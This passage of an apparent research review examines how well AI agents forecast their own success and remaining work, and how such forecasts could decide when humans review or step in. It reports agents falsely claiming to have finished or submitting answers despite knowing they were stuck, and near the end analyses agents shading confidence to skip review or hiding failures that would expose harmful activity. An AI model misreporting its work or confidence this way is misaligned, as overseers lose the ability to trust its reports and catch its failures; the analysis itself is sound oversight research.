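| Questions | Forecast | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Stated confidence | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| | Calibrated | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| GPQA | Stated confidence | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| | Calibrated | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
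| Humanity's Last Exam | Stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| | Calibrated | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.64 |

The improvement on Humanity's Last Exam is probably the weakest evidence that the model can predict individual runs, even though it looks the largest. The AUROC hardly changed, and if the agent succeeded 10% of the time, a constant forecast of 10% would also have earned a Brier score of 0.09. The model may mostly have learned that the agent nearly always fails. On the other two sets, the model also became clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

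Zhang and colleagues then tested the method on kinds of task it hadn't been trained on. A version trained on SimpleQA worked about as well on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, as a version trained on HotpotQA. On GPQA, the SimpleQA version had an ECE of 0.30, which was three times that of a version trained on GPQA but lower than the agent's own 0.45.

Calibration can fail on new tasks even when discrimination doesn't. A version trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, had an ECE of 0.50 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 0.03 for the version trained on that exam. Both had an AUROC of about 0.64, so they ranked the runs about equally well. The transferred version presumably predicted a success rate closer to that of the easier MMLU-Pro questions. Adjusting its predictions using a short record of how often the agent succeeds on the new tasks could correct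 much of that error.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a general version on seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants. The general version's ECE was 0.12, better than the 0.14 of a version trained on GAIA. But its AUROC was worse (0.65 against 0.69), and its Brier score of 0.245 was barely better than the 0.25 you would get by always answering 50%.

As tested, the method needs the completed run, because its features include the last step and averages over all steps. It can help decide whether to trust a finished answer, but these results don't show that it can warn of failure while the agent is still working. Zhang and colleagues argue that the same features could work on partial runs, but in *Last Step Matters*, token probabilities gave little early warning. The method also works only with models whose providers reveal token probabilities. The models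 tested, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, date from 2025 or earlier.

### Predicting success during the run

Other separate predictors can forecast the outcome of unfinished runs. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained one on partial runs and let it stop a run once it gave success or failure a probability above 90%. On τ²-bench, it stopped 45% of runs early, predicted 84% of those correctly and saved 20% of all steps. On BFCLv3, a benchmark for tool use, it stopped 37% early, predicted 90% of those correctly and saved 16% of steps. Its 84% accuracy on τ²-bench is below the 90% threshold, so this predictor was overconfident too.

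*EarlyEval* (2026) trains two predictors for each benchmark, one to recognize coming success and the other coming failure. To make testing new agents cheaper, it stops a run when either predictor is confident. The predictors don't need earlier runs by the agent being tested. Stopping on a predicted success makes sense in a test, where only the score matters, but someone who wants the finished work still has to let the agent complete it.

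Much of what such predictors learn may be which tasks are hard. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite work by Ge and colleagues in which a predictor reached an AUROC of 0.84 on SWE-bench Verified before the run began, and 0.79 using only the problem description. Predicted difficulty can still be useful. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under fixed token budgets, dividing the tokens among tasks by predicted difficulty worked better than stopping runs that looked likely to fail. Stopping began to help only when a predictor could tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task with an AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93, far above what early predictors reach.

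### Estimating steps and running time

Systems that run models for many users have another reason to forecast remaining work, because completing the shortest jobs first lowers the average waiting time when jobs have to queue. *JS²* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many steps each agent still needs and gives priority to the agent with the fewest.

If the agent has written a plan with P steps and has reached step k, the system estimates that P − k steps remain. Without a plan, it averages the number of steps that past runs by the same kind of agent on the same kind of work still needed at step k. It gives priority to runs that were in a similar state, which it identifies from words indicating errors, retries, completion or termination. Suppose an agent has just hit an error at step 4, and three past runs that also hit an error at step 4 took 9, 11 and 13 steps in total. Those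 runs needed 5, 7 and 9 more steps, so the estimate is 7.

Wen and colleagues measured how often the system correctly predicted which of two jobs had fewer steps left. It was right 84% of the time overall, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure includes agents that write a plan and then follow it. The system was right every time for these agents, apparently because their plans had already fixed the number of steps. For the two kinds of agent that decide what to do as they go, it was right 75% and 76% of the time.

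The predictions were accurate enough for scheduling. In one test, adding the scheduler cut the average completion time from 64.6 to 44.5 seconds, and perfect knowledge of the remaining steps would have cut it to 43.0. The jobs were short, and the study didn't ask the agents for their own estimates, so it doesn't show whether they could have ordered the queue just as well.

A separate predictor can also work without past runs. *AgentDecarbonizer* (Yan, Li and Liu, 2026) schedules agents' work for times and places with cleaner electricity, so it must predict whether a delayed job will still meet its deadline. A small language model, Gemma 4 with about 4 billion parameters, reads the task, divides it into phases and estimates a time for each. It revises the total as the agent makes progress. The estimates were too long for all six workloads, and by a larger proportion for the shorter ones. Agents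 also overestimate their own time, but Yan and colleagues designed these estimates to be cautious, and every workload met its deadline.

### Records of past runs or knowledge of the task?

The predictor in *TokenCast* had an outside view of the agent and had also learned from many runs by the same models on similar tasks, while the agent had no such record. On a new type of task, without further training, the predictor's error in estimating the remaining tokens was 47% higher than the agent's. Its error was 9% lower than the agent's after training on 10 tasks of the new type, and 15% lower after 20. Changing the harness also removed most of the predictor's advantage over the past median.

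This suggests using the agent's estimate for unfamiliar work and switching to a trained predictor after about a dozen similar tasks. A fairer test would give the agent the same records as the predictor, for example by listing in its prompt how much work the most similar past runs took. The agent might then do better, since the estimate it makes before a run, from reading the task alone, is already more accurate than the median of past runs.

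Some predictors already combine the agent's plan with other information. The number of unfinished items on the agent's to-do list was among TokenCast's most useful inputs during a run, almost as important as the size of the latest input. The scheduler in *JS²* also uses the agent's plan when there is one. Both methods compute an estimate from what the agent still plans to do, so they don't have to ask the agent for that estimate, which it tends to get wrong.

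A more direct combination would add the agent's numerical estimate to the predictor's inputs, or simply average the two forecasts. Before a run, when their errors are about the same size, even a plain average could help. If the errors of two equally accurate and unbiased forecasts have a correlation of r, averaging multiplies the typical error by

√((1 + r) / 2).

If the two forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, combining the forecasts reduces the error by 13%. The gain would disappear if both forecasts made the same errors on the same tasks, and the published averages don't show how often that happens.

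## Can an agent's forecast decide when a human should step in?

An agent's forecast isn't yet enough to decide when a human should step in. It can help a person choose which finished work to check if someone has compared earlier forecasts with results and the forecasts separate good runs from bad ones. Agents left to decide whether to ask for help often don't ask when they need it.

### When a review is worth its cost

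Suppose an agent has finished a task and a person has to decide whether to check the result. Let p be the chance that the work succeeded, L the loss if a failure goes unnoticed, d the share of failures that a review catches, and R the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. With one, it is R + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. The review is worth its cost when

(1 − p) × d × L > R.

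If a review costs $20 and catches 80% of failures, and an unnoticed failure costs $200, then reviewing a failed task saves $160 on average, before the cost of the review. A review is worth its cost when the chance of failure is above 20/160, or 12.5%, so the person should check any task whose forecast chance of success is below 87.5%.

An agent that always forecasts a 90% chance of success would never get a review under this rule. If it succeeds 35% of the time, as GPT-5.2-Codex did in Kaddour and colleagues' study, the average loss is 0.65 × $200 = $130 per task. Reviewing every task would cost $20 + 0.65 × 0.2 × $200 = $46 per task.

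Someone with a record of past runs could rescale the forecasts to 35%. The forecasts would then be perfectly calibrated, and the rule would send every task to review. This would save $84 per task but no human attention, since the reviewer would do the same work as someone who ignored the forecasts and reviewed everything.

To reduce human review, a forecast has to pick out a group of runs that succeed more than 87.5% of the time, or more than seven successes for every failure. When only 35% of all runs succeed, there are 0.54 successes for every failure, so the forecast that marks this group must be more than 13 times as common among successes as among failures. Even a perfect forecast would save little at that success rate, because reviewing only the failures would still cost $39 per task. Forecasts save the most when the agent's success rate is close to the 87.5% threshold. At the threshold,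 reviewing everything and reviewing nothing both cost $25 per task, while a perfect forecast would cut the cost to $7.50.

The final confidence of Li and colleagues' web research agents was among the better signals. Out of 100 runs, 53 have confidence below 90% and are flagged, and 47 of those fail. Of the 47 unflagged runs, 15 fail. With the same review cost and catch rate, checking the flagged runs pays if an unnoticed failure costs more than about $28, and checking the unflagged runs pays if it costs more than about $78. The forecast therefore changes the decision only when a failure costs between those two amounts. At $200, a person should still check every run.

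The share of failures that reviews catch also varies. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), people check more carefully when checking is easy or when they are aware of the consequences of a mistake, though most of this evidence predates long-running agents. If a reviewer skims and catches only 40% of failures, the threshold in the example falls from 87.5% to 75%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a fuller version of the rule that includes a limit on reviewers' hours. It also recommends measuring how often reviewers mistakenly change work that was already right.

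Even when people review only the cases in which an AI system has low confidence, they can still have a lot to review. *READY or Not* (2026) tested AI systems on medical judgments and found that policies of this kind sent an average of 53% of cases to a person.

### Five decisions that need different information

Accepting finished work is only one of the decisions that a forecast might inform.

| Decision | When it pays |
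|---|---|
| Start the task | The chance of success times its value exceeds the cost of trying plus the expected damage from failing |
| Ask a question | The answer would raise the chance of success by enough to justify the interruption |
| Stop the run | The chance of success times its value is less than the cost of the remaining work |
| Restart | A new attempt is likelier to succeed than this one, by enough to pay for repeating the work |
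| Accept without review | A review would cost more than the loss it would prevent on average |

A success forecast alone is rarely enough to decide when a human should step in. Deciding whether to stop the agent also requires a forecast of the remaining work, and deciding whether to restart it requires knowing if this attempt is going worse than a typical attempt at the same task. Whether the agent should ask the user a question depends on why its forecast is low. If it forecasts a 40% chance of success because it doesn't know which file the user meant, it could gain a lot from asking, but it may gain nothing if the task is simply hard.

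Some evidence supports using forecasts to choose which tasks to start, because most models rank tasks better than chance, but someone first has to lower the probabilities to match past results. An agent's final confidence helps people decide whether to accept its work on some research tasks, but much less on code, and agents often falsely claim to have finished. In Li and colleagues' tests, restarting after a low-confidence answer worked better than interrupting the run. Stopping early saved tokens in Lin and colleagues' study, but in other tests it also ended many runs that would have succeeded. The evidence is weakest for using forecasts to help agents ask questions at the right time.

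### How often Claude Code stops and people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often control passes between people and its coding agent, Claude Code, using data from late 2025 to early 2026. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

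Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%, according to the software vendor Cosmic's blog post about the study. Interruptions also increased with task complexity, but more slowly than questions did.

People with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Anthropic explains that newcomers approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks.

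Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing credentials or access (12%) and get approval (11%). None of these reasons is an expectation that the work will fail. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). An earlier question from Claude might have prevented some of the interruptions for missing context or corrections.

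Claude asks more questions on complex tasks, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty. Anthropic also cautions that Claude "may not be stopping at the right moments" and may ask unnecessary questions. An agent that asked at random would also ask more on complex tasks if they took more steps. With a 1% chance of asking at each step, it would ask in 5% of five-step turns and 18% of twenty-step turns. Counts of stops and interruptions aren't enough to judge the timing, because they don't show which questions were necessary or which necessary questions the agent never asked.

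### Controlled tests of asking for help

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured both by deliberately creating gaps in the instructions for 300 tasks, half of them software repairs and half database queries. Each task had about four gaps, which were missing, ambiguous or contradictory details. For example, one query asked about "quick" pit stops without defining "quick".

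The agent could ask a simulated human questions. The simulated human was a language model that supplied the missing detail when asked about a real gap and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks | Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
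|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

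The fall in solved tasks makes the agents' judgment look worse than it was, because an agent had to resolve every gap to succeed. An agent with a 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four in only 14% of attempts. The share of gaps an agent asked about is a fairer measure, and on software tasks no model asked about much more than a third.

Most of the gaps became visible only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, and only 11% when it could read the request but not explore the database. An agent making a forecast from the request alone would probably miss most of the gaps too.

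Noticing a problem and asking about it also turned out to be separate skills. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify the failures. In 45% of one category of Claude's failures, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) reports a similar problem in an agent that sets up engineering design problems from written briefs. Letting the agent ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions on tasks with nothing missing. Restricting it to questions about details it had marked as assumptions removed the unnecessary questions but lost three correct results, because it didn't ask about details it had marked.

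Agents can avoid some unnecessary questions by exploring the code first. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), Claude Sonnet models did this and asked roughly four questions per task, while DeepSeek and Qwen models asked five or six and learned about as much. *CONTRA* (2026) tested coding agents built on newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5, and reports that methods that leave the decision to the model often miss necessary questions. Its own method generates a wide range of possible questions and then filters them.

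Training may help as well. Trinh and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a bonus for the share of gaps it found. Ignoring the bonus, asking a question raises the expected reward only if the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, so the reward in effect sets a threshold for interrupting a person. After training, the model asked about more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved results on software tasks, and vice versa, though each test set had only 30 tasks.

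### When an answer comes too late

An agent can ask a good question too late for the answer to help. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing detail at different points. Each point was a percentage of the number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. The table gives the share of cases solved in at least one of three attempts, for missing details about the goal and about which data to use.

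| Tasks | Missing detail | Given at start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Tool use | Data | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Code repair | Goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Code repair | Data | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Office work | Goal | 20% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 12% |

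Learning the goal was worth much less after the first 10% of the work on tool-use tasks, but it still helped at 90% on code repair. The results don't generally support the claim in the paper's summary that answers after the midpoint leave agents worse off than no answer. On code repair, a late answer was always better than none. The clearest case of harm was for missing data on tool-use tasks, at 25% compared with 33% without an answer, a difference of only about two of the 28 cases.

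Gulati and colleagues then let three models ask questions freely in 300 sessions of office work with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average first asking 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average first asking halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. They conclude that no model asks at the best time. However, the evidence that agents need to ask early comes mainly from the tool-use tasks. On the office tasks, where they recorded the questions, supplying the goal made no clear difference at any point in the run. GPT-5.2 also succeeded in fewer of these sessions than Claude (3% versus 11%), despite asking in more of them.

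### Which kind of doubt calls for a question

A single confidence figure mixes doubt about the request with doubt about the work. Matsnev therefore had agents report the two separately and ask for clarification when their doubt about the request reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Half of the tasks left out something the agent needed. Matsnev scored the agents by F1, which combines the share of questions that were necessary with the share of incomplete tasks on which the agent asked. Across five models, including GPT-5.1 and GLM-4.7, separate reports raised F1 by an average of about 0.28 compared with a single confidence figure.

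The agents were still not good at deciding when to ask. Because half of the tasks were incomplete, an agent that asked every time would have an F1 of 0.67. The average F1 with separate reports was 0.68 on household tasks and 0.46 on shopping tasks. GPT-5.1 asked on about half of the incomplete household tasks, and 94% of its requests there were necessary. It asked on 11% of the incomplete shopping tasks, and only 27% of its requests there were necessary.

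To decide when to ask a person for help, an agent needs more than an exact measure of its own uncertainty. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one person. Each agent can search for a missing detail, ask the person, or do work that doesn't need the detail. An agent with other work to do may gain by asking early, because the answer can arrive while it works. Failed searches also strengthen the case for asking. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the detail is in the company's records, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success, but after two failures the third has only about a 14% chance.

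The paper proves that no policy that handles each agent separately is always optimal, because every question delays the others. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that accounts for pairs of tasks cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. The model assumes that agents have the true probability that a search will succeed, which real agents would have to estimate.

### Thinking again before calling anyone

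A harness can have the agent reconsider before it interrupts a person. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, developed AUQ, the reflection method in Li and colleagues' comparison, and tested it on 2025 models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In full, it works as follows:

1. With each proposed action, the agent states its confidence and explains any doubts. Both stay in the history that it reads at later steps.
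2. If its confidence reaches a threshold, set between 80% and 95%, it carries out the action.
3. Otherwise it puts the action aside and generates three alternatives, using its written doubts as a guide.
4. Each distinct action scores the total confidence of the alternatives that chose it, divided by three. The agent carries out the action with the highest score.

Each action's score is the sum of its confidences divided by the number of alternatives. If two alternatives are to open a drawer, with 70% and 80% confidence, and a third is to go with the fridge, at 95%, the drawer scores 0.50 and the fridge 0.32, so the drawer is chosen. If the score is still too low and the agent was working from a shortened history, it reads the full history and tries again.

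AUQ raised the success rate from 64% to 74% on 140 simulated household tasks and from 29% to 43% on 140 shopping tasks. Zhang and colleagues write that on the household tasks it corrected 14.3% of the ordinary agent's failures and lost 3.6% of its successes, but those percentages are shares of all 140 tasks. AUQ corrected 20 of the 51 failures (39%) and failed on 5 of the 89 tasks the ordinary agent had completed (6%), so it did better than the paper's wording suggests.

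Most of the gain came from reconsidering actions. Keeping the doubts in the history without reconsidering added only about two points on each set of tasks. When Matsnev retested keeping the doubts in the history on five models, average success was 28.6% without them and 27.8% with them.

Small changes in the threshold had a large effect on how often the agent stopped to think. In one comparison, raising it from 85% to 90% increased the number of reconsidered steps over 140 tasks from 1,000 to 2,097, or from about 7 to 15 per task, while the success rate rose from 88% to 92%. The extra computation may be worth it, but few people would accept being interrupted 15 times per task.

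Reconsidering can also remove a useful warning. Confidence often rose more on runs that failed than on runs that succeeded, partly because successful runs started with high confidence and had little room to rise. But in some failing runs, the agent began with justified doubts and became confident in a wrong plan while reflecting, which Zhang and colleagues call "delusional confirmation". A harness that called a person only if confidence stayed low after reflection would miss these runs. AUQ's algorithm has no step that hands the decision to a person, so the results don't show how often this would happen.

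A harness could also pass the work to a stronger model before calling a person. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a threshold for this handoff from the agent's running estimate of its own success. The benefits depend on how well calibrated that estimate is, and the evidence for them comes mainly from simulations.

### Could an agent shade its forecast?

All of these rules assume that agents report what they expect, but training can change what they report. An agent may learn to give high forecasts if they let its work skip review and training rewards work that gets through. It may also learn to give low forecasts if they bring help without a penalty.

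Rewarding accurate forecasts reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. Under the Brier score, an agent that reports c when its true chance of success is p raises its expected penalty by (c − p)² compared with reporting p. If forecasts below 87.5% trigger a review, reporting 88% would add 0.078 to the expected penalty for an agent with a 60% chance, but only 0.0009 for one with an 85% chance. If avoiding a review were worth 0.01 in the same units, any agent less than 10 points below the threshold would gain by overstating its chance.

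Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence a model reports may differ from whatever guides its decisions. In their contract experiment, the reported confidence predicted the models' decisions well, which suggests the difference was small. But the models had nothing to gain by misreporting, because their pay depended only on which contracts they accepted and completed. The experiment therefore doesn't show what agents would do if their forecasts determined whether they were reviewed.

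Random checks protect against both shading and honest error. They are also needed to measure how often accepted work fails, because nobody reviews it otherwise. Reviewing 5% of accepted tasks at $20 per review adds an average of $1 per accepted task, and 2,000 accepted tasks give 100 checks. If reviewers catch 80% of failures and find 10 in those 100 checks, the true failure rate is about 12.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 20%. In the earlier example, skipping reviews saves money only if the failure rate is below 12.5%, so 100 checks would not be enough to show whether it does.

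Better self-forecasts could also aid misuse. Barkan and colleagues note that an agent that can predict its failures could avoid those that would expose harmful activity.
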